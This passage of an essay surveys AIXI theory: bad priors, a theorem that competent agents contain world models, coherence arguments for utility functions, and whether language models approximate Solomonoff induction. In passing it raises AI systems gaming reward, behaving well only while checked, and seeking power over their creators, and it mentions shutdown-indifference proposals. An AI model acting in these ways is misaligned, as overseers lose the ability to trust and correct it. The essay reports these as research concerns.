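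This prior is still universal, because every computable environment has some weight. It doesn't look very strange either, since with a threshold of 0.01, the universal computer behind it needs just seven extra bits to run any ordinary hypothesis. Seven bits would hardly matter for pure prediction, but they can keep an agent from ever trying anything, and so from learning. We could try to exclude bad priors by allowing only computers that can imitate some standard one with a short program, but then, as Leike and Hutter say, everything depends on the choice of the standard.

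This seriously undermines the claim that AIXI is optimal. AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score close to the minimum Legg-Hutter intelligence when measured with another prior, and there is a prior under which doing nothing scores close to the maximum. Hutter had also shown that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property, because for every policy there are environments that reward it and punish the alternatives. They conclude that the remaining optimality results for AIXI are either trivial or dependent on the choice of universal computer.

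AIXI is still guaranteed to learn to predict the rewards of what it does, but not of what it never tries. Extra exploration would force it to find out more, and Tor Lattimore designed an agent, BayesExp, that explores in this way. In every computable environment, BayesExp's performance, averaged over time, approaches the best still available to it. But it has to take actions that it expects to lose a great deal of reward or to be extremely dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by walking into a trap, because the best still available to it there is poor.

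Cole Wyeth doesn't see the result as an obstacle to the theory. He thinks it shows that a universal prior always encodes some knowledge, so it is never a neutral starting point. An agent that avoids exploring because it expects ruin is acting sensibly given its beliefs. Because AIXI learns correctly from whatever happens to it, people can correct its mistakes by giving it a suitable history. A participant in the forum discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* similarly suggested a learning phase in which operators override the agent's controls and make it do things it would never choose.

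This works in the example, where the operators make the agent act once and the reward of 1 it receives rules out the hell hypothesis. But if the hypothesis had been true, the agent would have lost all its future reward, so the operators must already know that acting is safe. Wyeth's reply is reasonable as a defence of AIXI as a theory of learning, but it concedes that much of the agent's competence comes from outside the equation. Genewein and colleagues similarly suggest that the remedy for an arbitrary prior may be to collect as much relevant data as possible and train a predictor on it.

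Bad priors also weaken the claim that more capable systems will converge on AIXI. Leike and Hutter prove that if the agent cares only about a fixed number of steps, then for every policy there is a universal prior that makes AIXI follow that policy exactly. In that case every agent, even one that sits still, is already some version of AIXI. Predicting that future systems will converge on "some version of AIXI" is therefore uninformative until someone specifies which priors count.

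### What a capable agent has to know

A stronger argument would start from what a machine can do and work out what it must contain, without assuming anything about its prior. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proves a theorem of this kind. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that a machine could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without any internal representation of its surroundings. Richens and colleagues set out to show that this cannot work for agents that are good at many long tasks.

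The agent acts in an environment with a finite number of states. It can see which state it is in, the probabilities of what happens next never change, and it can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal as an instruction and does not randomise. The simplest goals are to bring about some state now, at the next step or eventually. More complicated goals chain several of these together or offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs on a machine or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest chain.

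The theorem assumes only that the agent is competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best that any agent could manage, where δ is between 0 and 1. It assumes nothing about how the agent works or how it was trained. Richens and colleagues show that someone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can recover the environment's probabilities from its choices.

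To see how, suppose that a lever opens a door 30% of the time, and an observer wants to find out this rate. She gives the agent a goal with two alternatives, both of which involve pulling the lever ten times. The first succeeds if the door opens at most r times, and the second succeeds if it opens more than r times. Each alternative also requires a different first action, so that action shows which one the agent has chosen.

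The chance of at most two openings in ten pulls is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%. A perfect agent therefore bets on "more than r" when r is 0, 1 or 2, and on "at most r" when r is 3 or higher. From where the agent switches, the observer can work out that the lever opens the door between about 26% and 35% of the time. With 100 pulls, the agent switches at 30, and the range narrows to between 29.6% and 30.6%. The observer can repeat this for every action in every state to get a complete set of probabilities, which is what Richens and colleagues mean by a world model.

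An imperfect agent makes the switch less sharp. When r is 2, the alternatives have success rates of 38% and 62%. An agent with δ = 0.4 only has to achieve 60% of the best possible rate, which is 37%, so it may pick the worse one. But it can't make such mistakes when the alternatives are far apart. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability P is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

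For P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 101, the bound is about 0.07. At depth 10,001, it is 0.007. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must have an accurate model if it can do so on deep enough goals. At depth 10,001, the bound for such an agent is 0.02.

They also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents broke the theorem's assumption, because there were always some goals they failed at completely. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it was more accurate when the agents could handle longer goals, improving at about the rate the theorem would predict.

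The requirement of long goals is essential. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent whose goals all concern the next step can act perfectly without its behaviour revealing anything about the probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that randomise and to environments that they can only partly see. For agents that randomise, δ has to be below one half. Otherwise, in the lever example, an agent could toss a coin to choose between "at most r" and "more than r". Exactly one of these will come true, so the agent would succeed half the time, which is always at least half of the best possible rate. Its first move would then reveal nothing. When δ is below one half, randomising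 makes the recovered model less accurate but doesn't prevent its recovery. Cifuentes also uses simpler goals, each of which combines just two sequences of subgoals.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is good evidence that capable systems will have something like AIXI's first feature, a predictive model. Two very capable agents in the same environment must encode nearly the same facts about it, however different their designs. So the agents converge on the truth about their environment, but AIXI is only one of many possible agents that would know it.

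Even for the first feature, the theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model. Richens and colleagues note that it does not show how the agent uses that information, for example in planning. A giant table of responses that met the standard of competence would contain a world model in this sense. The theorem therefore can't distinguish an agent that works through possible futures from one that has only learned good responses.

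It also gives no support to a simplicity prior. AIXI starts without knowing which computable world it is in, whereas the agent in the theorem may know a single environment and be helpless in any other. Nothing follows about how it came by its knowledge, or whether it could learn something new. (Whether the pretraining of language models approximates Solomonoff induction is a separate question, and one would have to answer it by looking at how they learn.)

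Unlike AIXI, the agent in the theorem has no fixed objective. It is given a new goal with each task and pursues that. Arguments that capable agents are pushed toward a stable utility function rely on other premises, about the consistency of their choices. The theorem assumes a boundary between agent and world, so it can't be evidence that capable agents need one either.

The result also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which limits how well it applies to dangerous situations. A world like this has no traps, so it excludes the hell in Leike and Hutter's example and every other irreversible mistake. The error bound is also loose for rare events. If something happens one time in a thousand, an agent with δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 101 may be wrong about its probability by nearly 0.005, which is nearly five times the probability itself. Such an agent could be highly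 competent in ordinary conditions without knowing that a certain action occasionally causes a disaster.

### Convergence in theory and in training

AIXI Labs' conjecture covers only agents that keep learning from reward over long horizons, and the founders list several questions they would have to answer to make it rigorous. One is how limits on computing power and model size interact with the preference for simple hypotheses. Another is whether some other prediction method that is also computable in the limit is better than Solomonoff induction. If there is one, the most capable systems may not be becoming more like AIXI, even if they are all becoming more like each other.

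A commenter on *Announcing AIXI Labs* finds it plausible that someone can define a sequence of agents that get closer and closer to AIXI. But the commenter sees little reason to believe that developers' systems will follow such a sequence as they become more capable and take on longer tasks.

The limit-computable version of AIXI that Leike and Hutter found supports the first claim, because stopping its computation later and later produces a sequence of the required kind. But every system in this sequence is the same program with more time to run, so the sequence is no evidence for or against the second claim, which is about what happens when developers use their extra computing power to train a larger neural network on more tasks.

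The commenter doubts the second claim mainly because developers use reward as a signal, whereas for AIXI it is the goal. If a system learns to score highly without doing what the developers wanted, they regard this as a failure and change the training. The difference matters a great deal when people want something they can't easily measure. It hardly matters in a simple computer game, where the developers do want the highest score and the agent is too weak to cheat.

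If this is right, developers select systems for their ability to collect reward, but they also select training methods that convey what people want. The commenter thinks this explains why developers now combine pretraining with reinforcement learning in short episodes. People can judge what a system did in one episode fairly easily, the reward channel is relatively secure, and pretraining may make it easier to predict how the system will generalize. The commenter expects developers to move to longer horizons and continual learning only if the new methods still convey what people want, which would keep them away from an agent like AIXI.

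The objection seems logically correct to me, since a theorem about the best reward maximiser does not show that training produces reward maximisers. It is less secure as a forecast, because it assumes that developers will notice when training stops conveying their wishes, and a capable system might behave well for as long as anyone is checking. Developers also have commercial reasons to want systems that can work for a long time without supervision, so they might accept a method that conveys their wishes less reliably.

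There was a similar disagreement before language models became prominent. In their 2018 review, Everitt and colleagues report Eric Drexler's view that an AGI need not be an agent that plans to achieve a goal. He thought AI research could become superhumanly intelligent as AI tools took over more of the work, without any of the tools being an agent. Nick Bostrom and the writer Gwern Branwen worried that the incentives to turn such tools into agents would be too strong. Those incentives favour long-term planning, a feature of AIXI. They do not obviously favour an agent that treats its reward as the goal, because customers want the finished project they pay for.

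The founders' comments suggest that they don't think more capable systems have to become more like AIXI. When another participant worried about their building approximations of AIXI, they replied that they would not advocate using reinforcement learning to make language models more like AIXI, and would if anything argue against it. That advice makes sense only if developers can influence how AIXI-like their systems become.

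The commenter also says the conjecture would be more convincing if someone constructed a sequence of agents, starting with systems like today's that are trained in short episodes, in which each agent is better than the last at working out what a person wants and helping to bring it about. At some point in the sequence, an agent would have to stop responding to what the person is trying to convey and pursue reward as AIXI would. Such a sequence would show how ordinary progress could lead to AIXI even though developers were selecting against it at every step.

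## Must an advanced agent have a utility function?

A capable agent has to know a great deal about its world, but that doesn't mean it has a fixed objective, the third of AIXI's features. The best-known argument that it would have one comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and, later, Eliezer Yudkowsky. They argued that a machine will waste things it values unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility, and that a sufficiently advanced machine won't do this. Their argument relies on a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s.

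### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The theorem is about an agent that chooses between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery with one entry. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that the agent's preferences have four properties, usually called axioms.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
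- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does when each comes with the same chance of getting some third thing instead.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it will give up a certain Y for a gamble between X and Z if the odds are good enough, and will refuse the gamble if they are bad enough.

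An agent's preferences have all four properties if and only if there is a way to assign a number u to every outcome such that

$$X\succsim Y\iff\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)\;\ge\;\sum_j q_j\,u(y_j)$$

where X gives outcome $x_i$ with probability $p_i$, Y gives outcome $y_j$ with probability $q_j$, and the sign on the left means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y. In other words, the agent always goes for the higher expected utility.

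An agent's utilities can be worked out from its choices between gambles. An observer assigns a utility of 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. To find the utility of a third outcome in between, she offers the agent a choice between that outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, and varies the odds until the agent has no preference. If that happens at a 70% chance of the best outcome, the middle outcome has a utility of 0.7. The observer can now predict choices she has never seen. For example, a 50% chance of the middle outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.35, so the agent will give it up for a 40% chance of the best outcome, with the worst otherwise.

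The theorem is about whether a utility function can describe the agent's choices, not about whether the agent contains one. It also gives no reason to expect a machine's preferences to have the four properties, so Omohundro and Yudkowsky needed a second argument for that.

### Money pumps

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and each preference is strong enough that it would pay $1 to trade up. It starts with A and pays a trader $1 to swap A for C, another $1 to swap C for B, and another $1 to swap B for A. Each trade follows the agent's preferences, but it now has A again and is $3 poorer. After a hundred rounds, it has lost $300.

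An agent that knew about all three offers in advance could do better. It would realise that accepting the second offer leads to the third, and so to A minus 3. It would therefore stop after the first trade, with C and a loss of 1, which it prefers to the A it started with. More elaborate pumps are supposed to work even on agents that foresee the whole sequence. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book of them in 2022.

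*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), by the philosopher Adam Bales, traces the use of this argument for AI to a 2008 paper by Omohundro and a 2015 essay by Yudkowsky. Developers work hard to make systems competent, the better ones survive in the market, and AI increasingly helps to improve its successors. A system open to a money pump is less competent, so these pressures should remove whatever makes the pump possible. If every violation of the four axioms makes some pump possible, the end result is a system that acts as if it were maximising expected utility.

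If the argument worked, an advanced agent would need a utility function however it was built. Competence on long tasks also seems to require a predictive model, and an agent with both would share a good deal with AIXI.

### Utility functions for everyone

Any behaviour maximises some utility function, and in 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that this may leave the conclusion without any content. For a given policy, the function is

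$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An agent that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, which is the maximum, so it maximises U. (If the interaction can end early, U also has to stay at zero after the first departure from the policy. Otherwise the agent might score more by departing from the policy to make the interaction last longer.) AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts the point.

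Even the victim of the money pump maximises a utility function. Bales imagines an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, a penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a penny to get the apple back. The agent may value a banana at time 1 above an apple at time 1, a carrot at time 2 above a banana at time 2, and an apple at time 3 above a carrot at time 3. Each swap would then be worth a penny to the agent, and its preferences would not violate transitivity, although they appear to.

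Shah also considered a robot that twitches because a random number generator controls its motors. It maximises some utility function, and nobody can exploit the robot, but it isn't trying to achieve anything in the ordinary sense. He also suggested imagining a world without any uncertainty. The independence and continuity axioms are about gambles, so they don't apply there, and the theorem requires only that the agent rank outcomes consistently. A consistent ranking can put anything at the top, including sitting still. The theorem therefore can't be the reason for believing that a superintelligence would be dangerous even in such a world.

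The obvious reply is to restrict what utility may depend on. If it may depend only on what the agent has at the end, the trades Bales's agent makes can't be justified, because it ends up with the same apple and three fewer pennies. Defenders of the coherence argument add that training imposes this kind of restriction, because a training process that grades results will give low scores to a system that trades in circles and will soon remove its preference for doing so.

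This seems right, but the argument now depends on a claim about training, which Shah did not dispute. He thought people probably would build goal-directed systems because they want things done, but he objected to presenting this as a consequence of mathematics. The difference matters in practice because developers can't change a theorem but can change how they train a system.

The right restriction is also hard to specify. Consider a purchasing program that buys parts as cheaply as it can but never pays a bribe. If only parts and money count, it seems to be wasting opportunities. But nobody can turn it into a money pump, and its owners may prefer it to one that would pay bribes. To describe it, we have to let utility depend on how it got the parts. If we let utility depend on everything that happens along the way, we get Shah's function again. The useful restriction is somewhere in between,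 and the four axioms don't help us find it.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's objection as technically sound but argues that the objection misses a connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. One way to look for such a connection is to ask how many observations a utility function saves someone who wants to predict the agent's choices. With 100 possible outcomes there are 4,950 pairs, and an agent could choose arbitrarily from each. If its choices are transitive, an observer can rank the outcomes after fewer than 600 well-chosen comparisons and use the ranking to predict more than 4,300 others. Shah's function saves no observations, because an observer has to know the agent's whole policy before writing the function down.

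In this sense, having a utility function is a matter of degree, and the claim that an agent has one can be false. Whether more capable systems have one to a greater degree is an empirical question, which researchers have begun to study by measuring the preferences of language models.

### Preferences with gaps

Shah accepted the usual reading of the theorems but questioned whether it mattered. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, examined the theorems themselves in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). People had often cited certain "coherence theorems" for the claim that an agent is liable to choose a dominated strategy if it can't be represented as maximising expected utility, but Thornley found no theorem that establishes this. A strategy is dominated if it is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.

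Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve losses. The Dutch book theorems show that certain sets of bets guarantee a loss to anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability, but they don't constrain preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley thinks the mistaken idea came from Omohundro's 2007 claim to derive expected utility from a lack of vulnerabilities. In his view, the derivation overlooks completeness and continuity.

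The remaining arguments are money pumps, which depend on assumptions about how the agent will act. Thornley focuses on completeness because Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms all assume it.

An agent that has to choose between two options can still have incomplete preferences, because it can lack a preference between them without being indifferent. Thornley's test is to make one option slightly better. If an agent is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills, adding an eleventh bill to either pot will make it prefer that pot. But an agent with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may still have none when someone adds a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

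An agent with such a gap seems open to exploitation. Suppose it starts with the egg and the dollar (A+). It has no preference between A+ and the album (B), so it may trade A+ for B. It also has no preference between B and the egg alone (A), so it may then trade B for A. It now has the egg without the dollar, though it could have kept both.

However, the agent's preferences never required it to make these trades. Thornley proposes that such an agent should never take an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A+ for B, the agent can't accept A, because A is worse than A+, so it keeps the album. Following this rule doesn't leave the agent with something it likes less, since it had no preference between the album and the egg.

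Thornley shows that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent gives up A+ only if it can reach something no worse, such as B. Suppose the rule later forbids some option C that the agent prefers to B. The rule forbids C only if A+ is better than C, so by transitivity A+ is also better than B. This contradicts the assumption that B is no worse than A+.

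Thornley concludes that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid every money pump for completeness, even though it can't be represented as maximising expected utility. This is compatible with Shah, who showed that any agent can be represented that way, because the two mean different things by an outcome. If outcomes are the things the agent can own, no utility function fits. The agent chooses freely between A+ and B and between B and A, so all three would need the same utility. But it reliably chooses A+ over A, so A+ would need a higher utility than A. If outcomes are whole histories, they include what the agent turned down earlier, and Shah's construction works. So anyone who answers Shah by restricting utility to what the agent ends up with also has to answer Thornley.

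### Do gaps close?

The usual answer to Thornley is that incomplete preferences tend to become complete. One version of this argument starts from what his rule demands of the agent. *Why not subagents*, which calls it the Caprice Rule, raises a worry about short-sighted agents. Suppose an agent has A, and could trade A for B and then B for A+. Remembering the past doesn't help, because the agent hasn't turned anything down yet. If it doesn't foresee the second trade, it may keep A and miss A+, the better option. Real agents will sometimes be short-sighted, so perhaps they have an incentive to fill the gaps in their preferences.

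But complete preferences don't solve this problem. A short-sighted agent that prefers A to B will refuse the first trade and miss A+ too. Complete and transitive preferences do stop an agent from trading its way from A+ down to A, even if it forgets each trade immediately, because it only accepts things it considers at least as good as what it gives up. An agent with gaps in its preferences needs to remember what it gave up to get the same protection. That may matter for a simple system, but it is less of a burden for an advanced one, which could presumably record its trades.

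In another version of the argument, the agent is a committee in which every member has a veto, and a gap is a disagreement between members. Suppose there are two members and two kinds of offer, which turn up equally often. One kind gives the first member 3 and takes 1 from the second, and the other does the reverse. The member who would lose vetoes each offer, so the committee gets nothing. If the members agree in advance to accept both kinds, each can expect 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 per offer, so both are better off. If they extend the agreement to all offers, accepting whenever the gains exceed the losses, the committee maximises the sum of its members' utilities, and the gap closes without anyone having exploited it.

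This is a better argument, because the committee loses something by keeping its vetoes. But it depends on which offers the committee receives. If only offers of the first kind came, the second member would have no reason to give up its veto. The members must also be able to bind themselves, since whoever is about to lose 1 will want to back out. And developers may try to preserve certain gaps, because some proposals for making AI systems indifferent to being shut down require them.

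Bales is less convinced than Thornley that completeness is the weak point. He suspects that a money pump for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model how an AGI behaves, which he thinks is a different aim from Thornley's. He doesn't argue this in detail. Thornley's rule does seem to establish that an agent can have gaps in its preferences without being exploitable. The committee argument shows that gaps can disadvantage an agent in other ways, to a degree that depends on its circumstances.

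### Bales's critique

Bales reconstructs the whole argument as three premises.

- Exploitability: for each of the four axioms, an agent that violates it can be led through a series of trades to a guaranteed loss.
- Avoidance: AGI will not be exploitable in this way.
- Informativeness: knowing that an AGI acts as if it were maximising expected utility helps us to predict what it will do.

If exploitability and avoidance are both true, an AGI will satisfy all four axioms, so by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem it will act as if it were maximising expected utility. The argument includes the informativeness premise because a conclusion that predicted nothing would be useless. Bales rejects all three premises. He rejects informativeness for Shah's reason, and thinks it can be defended only if we learn something about which utility functions AGIs are likely to have.

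The exploitability premise fails because nobody has found a money pump for continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but won't accept any risk of C, however small, to get A instead of B. It will then pay a penny to avoid a risk of C, whether that risk is 10% or one in a trillion. This may seem foolish, but the agent isn't certain to lose anything by it, because it gets the reduction in risk it pays for. Bales thinks a sophisticated system might behave like this. His example is an AGI designed to promote wellbeing that regards the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad.

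We could drop continuity and use a more general theory, but we could then say even less about how the agent will behave. Bales prefers to treat continuity as a simplifying assumption. This seems reasonable. An agent that puts avoiding C above everything else still has clear priorities and is fairly predictable. Gaps and cycles in an agent's preferences make its behavior harder to predict.

His doubts about avoidance are more important, because they would apply even if there were a pump for every axiom. Companies compete hard, and many decide by a majority vote of the board. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, while Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Each director is consistent, but the board as a whole has the preferences of the agent that lost 3 per cycle. Such companies seem to survive anyway, either because hardly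 anyone can pump them or because voting has advantages that make up for the losses.

There is even some evidence that intelligence makes consistency harder. Bales cites a finding that many animals come close to satisfying the axioms, while humans violate them in various ways. This may be because humans make finer distinctions and so have more preferences that can conflict. Bales calls these considerations "far from decisive", and neither boards nor humans have had anything like the training that an AI system gets.

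He then compares the benefits of being immune to money pumps with the effort required. To profit from an agent's inconsistent preferences about, say, a rare mineral, someone has to know about them and have some of the mineral. Anyone that determined could probably exploit the agent in another way. Fraudsters lie, investors use their better knowledge of the market, and countries make threats, and all of these work on victims with perfectly consistent preferences. The effort of making a system consistent might therefore be better spent on teaching it finance.

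Consistency also takes a lot of computing power. If an agent distinguishes enough possible states of the world, working out which act has the highest expected utility becomes intractable, and some researchers have argued that merely acting as if one had worked it out is intractable too. Bales thinks approximations could avoid much of this difficulty, but they also take computing power.

The last, less obvious cost arises when an AI with cyclic preferences designs its successor. To make the successor's preferences transitive, the AI has to remove one of the preferences in the cycle and perhaps reverse it. If the designer prefers C to A and the successor prefers A to C, the successor will pay to swap C for A, which the designer considers a change for the worse. So we can't assume that an inconsistent AI would want to make its successors consistent.

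### What remains of the argument

Bales suggests a weaker version of the argument, in which the pressure against exploitable behaviour pushes AGI some way towards expected utility maximisation, mostly in situations that it is likely to meet and where exploitation would be a serious risk. Katja Grace (2021) likewise defends the idea of a force in that direction in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. AI Impacts also looks at how coherent agents differ from incoherent ones, assuming that things tend to become more coherent, all else being equal.

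Inconsistent preferences can hurt an agent even when no adversary exploits them. A cleaning robot that preferred the kitchen to the hall, the hall to the bedroom, and the bedroom to the kitchen would drive in circles until its battery ran out, and any sensible training process would soon correct this. But if an inconsistency appears only in situations that never arise in training, and does little harm when it appears, there is no reason to expect training to remove it.

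The weaker version therefore makes a falsifiable prediction that as systems become more capable, a fairly simple utility function should predict their behaviour better, at least where training and competition have punished waste. This doesn't mean the behaviour will fit such a function everywhere, or that the system will contain anything that works like one. The prediction also doesn't specify which utility function, which matters most for safety. Bales wonders whether the formal theory would add much once we knew what goals an AGI was likely to have. He recommends using the theory as one model among several.

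### AIXI without reward

AIXI satisfies the axioms by construction. It assigns a number to every possible future and averages the numbers by probability, so its preferences can't have gaps or cycles. But the number doesn't have to be a sum of rewards, as Wyeth and Hutter showed when they replaced it with a more general utility function. They did this partly because they worried that AIXI would seek power over its creators whatever rewards they gave it, and partly because safety researchers might want to specify the utility function themselves.

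They do require the function to be continuous, in a different sense from von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Events further in the future must matter less and less, so that a long enough initial part of a history nearly determines the value of the whole. Without this requirement, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t. Pressing at step 2 is worth 0.5, and pressing at step 100 is worth 0.99. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. Every policy can therefore be improved on, so no agent would fit a definition of AIXI as the agent with the best policy.

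Because some programs in AIXI's mixture stop printing percepts, the probabilities of what comes next add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the missing probability as ignorance rather than as a chance of death. The agent then judges each plan by the least favourable way of spreading the missing probability over the possible continuations.

The formula for this is the Choquet integral, which the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in the 1950s. For a utility function u that is never negative, it is

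$$\oint u\,d\nu=\int_0^\infty \nu(u\ge b)\,db$$

where ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that the agent's beliefs guarantee for a utility of at least b. It adds up these probabilities over every level b.

Suppose a plan leads to a utility of 10 with probability 0.5 and 4 with probability 0.3. The remaining 0.2 of probability is missing, and the worst possible outcome has a utility of 2. The agent is certain to get at least 2, which contributes 2 to the plan's value. It has a guaranteed probability of 0.8 of exceeding each level between 2 and 4, which contributes 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. For the levels between 4 and 10, the probability is 0.5, which contributes 0.5 × 6 = 3. The total is 6.6. Assigning the missing 0.2 to the worst possible outcome gives the same result, since 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.6. If the missing probability meant death and death had a utility of zero, the plan would be worth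 6.2. If the agent ignored the missing probability and scaled up the rest to sum to 1, the plan would be worth 7.75.

The choice can change what the agent does. In the earlier game, the safe action gives a reward of 1, and the risky one gives 2 but ends everything half the time. If nothing after the end has any value, playing safe is worth 1 and taking the risk is worth 2/3. If the agent instead treats the end as ignorance, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 in every cycle, because the game has no lower reward. Wyeth and Hutter note that the risky policy is then worth more than 2/3. Its value is 1 from the guaranteed rewards plus 1/3 from the chance of an extra 1 in each cycle, or 4/3 in all. The agent now takes the risk, although its probabilities and rewards are the same as before.

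Ordinary AIXI is a special case. If rewards are never negative and a reward of zero is always possible, the worst continuation is zero reward forever, which is worth the same as the interaction ending, so the Choquet integral equals the usual reward sum. A technical advantage of the Choquet integral is that a program can approximate it from below under mild conditions, which isn't true in general of the usual value when rewards can be negative. Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

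An agent that uses the Choquet integral in this setting still maximises expected utility, provided that each history that breaks off is given the score of its worst continuation. So von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to it as it does to ordinary AIXI. But not every agent that maximises expected utility in this setting can be described as using such an integral, because someone who interprets the end of a history as death can give death any score, including one that no Choquet integral of this kind would produce.

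Shah's objection applies again in Wyeth and Hutter's framework, because utility there can depend on the agent's own actions. Shah's function is defined using a chosen policy, and an agent maximises it by following that policy, whatever the prior. The function satisfies their continuity condition if later steps count for less. Every deterministic policy is therefore optimal for AIXI with some utility function, much as a suitable prior can make ordinary AIXI follow almost any policy. AIXI still differs from a mere description of behaviour, because someone specifies its utility function before it acts. By contrast, fitting a utility function to a trained system's choices doesn't show that the system contains one.

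## Do language models approximate the part of AIXI that predicts?

Whatever its utility function, AIXI has to predict what will follow an action before choosing it. It does this with Solomonoff induction, the part of AIXI that most resembles a language model. Both take a sequence and assign a probability to each possible continuation. Two predictors can produce similar output in very different ways, but there is also a mathematical argument, starting from the connection between prediction and compression, that pretraining pushes a network towards Solomonoff's method.

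### Prediction as compression

During pretraining, a model's loss on each token is the logarithm of 1 over the probability it gave to that token. In base 2, a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit and a probability of 1/8 costs 3. The losses over a whole text x add up to

$$L(x)=\sum_t\log_2\frac{1}{p(x_t\mid x_{<t})}=\log_2\frac{1}{p(x)}$$

where $x_{<t}$ is everything before token t. A technique called arithmetic coding turns any such predictor into a compressor whose output is at most a couple of bits longer than L(x). The sender and the receiver run the same predictor, so they always agree on which tokens are likely, and likely tokens get shorter codes. A text of 1,000 letters from a four-letter alphabet takes 2,000 bits without any prediction. It takes 1,000 bits if the model gives every correct letter a probability of 1/2, and about 322 bits if the probability is 0.8. So lowering the loss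 and compressing the data are the same task.

If a program of N bits prints x, that program alone contributes $2^{-N}$ to the universal prior of x, so Solomonoff induction's total loss on x is at most N bits. The first million digits of π take over 3 million bits to store directly, but a short program can compute them, so Solomonoff induction would compress them to no more than that program's length.

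Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) report in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* that large pretrained models compress data very well, but do worse than standard compression programs once the size of their parameters is included. A model that shrinks a file from 1 gigabyte to 0.1 saves nothing if the receiver also needs 10 gigabytes of parameters. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues also trained small models on 165 gigabytes of text, images or sound. These models could learn several kinds of data at once, but they generally did poorly on any kind missing from their training, which would not happen to a universal predictor.

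Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira warn in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) that the link between learning and compression has at times been only an informal analogy. To compare networks with Solomonoff induction, we need to know what minimising the loss makes a network do.

### Training on random programs

Imagine a bag of coins, half of which land heads 90% of the time and half 10% of the time. A network trains on many sequences of flips, each from one coin drawn from the bag. To minimise its loss, it has to give heads a probability of 50% on the first flip, 82% after one head and 89% after two. A statistician who knew the contents of the bag and used Bayes' rule would make the same forecasts. After training, the network's parameters stay fixed, but its forecasts still adapt to each new coin because its input includes the earlier flips. Language models pick up patterns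 from examples in a prompt in a similar way. Researchers call this in-context learning.

If we replace the coins with all possible programs and make shorter programs more common, the same argument leads to Solomonoff induction. Nobody can compute the universal prior, but we can easily sample from it by running random programs and recording what they print.

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues trained networks on samples of this kind. They wrote random programs in a language with seven instructions, stopped each program after 1,000 steps, and kept up to 256 symbols of output. They prove that as these limits and the amount of data grow, the best predictor of the data approaches Solomonoff induction. A network will approach it too if it is large enough to represent that predictor and training finds the right parameters. The researchers call these two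 assumptions unrealistic, so they ran experiments.

The experiments compared five architectures in three sizes each. One was the transformer, on which today's language models are based. The other four were recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. They were a plain version, the LSTM (which has a better-protected memory), one with an external stack, and one with an external tape. Besides random programs, the training data came from 15 tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, and from randomly drawn context trees, the simple predictors that the Monte Carlo version of AIXI used as hypotheses.

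A practical method computes the best possible forecasts for context trees. The largest transformer matched it, and the largest LSTM came close. Nobody can compute the best forecasts for random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues used a loose benchmark based on the length of the program that generated each sequence, not counting redundant instructions. All the networks beat this benchmark even though they saw only the programs' output. Larger networks did better, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict. Transformers trained only on random programs were also slightly more accurate on the 15 tasks.

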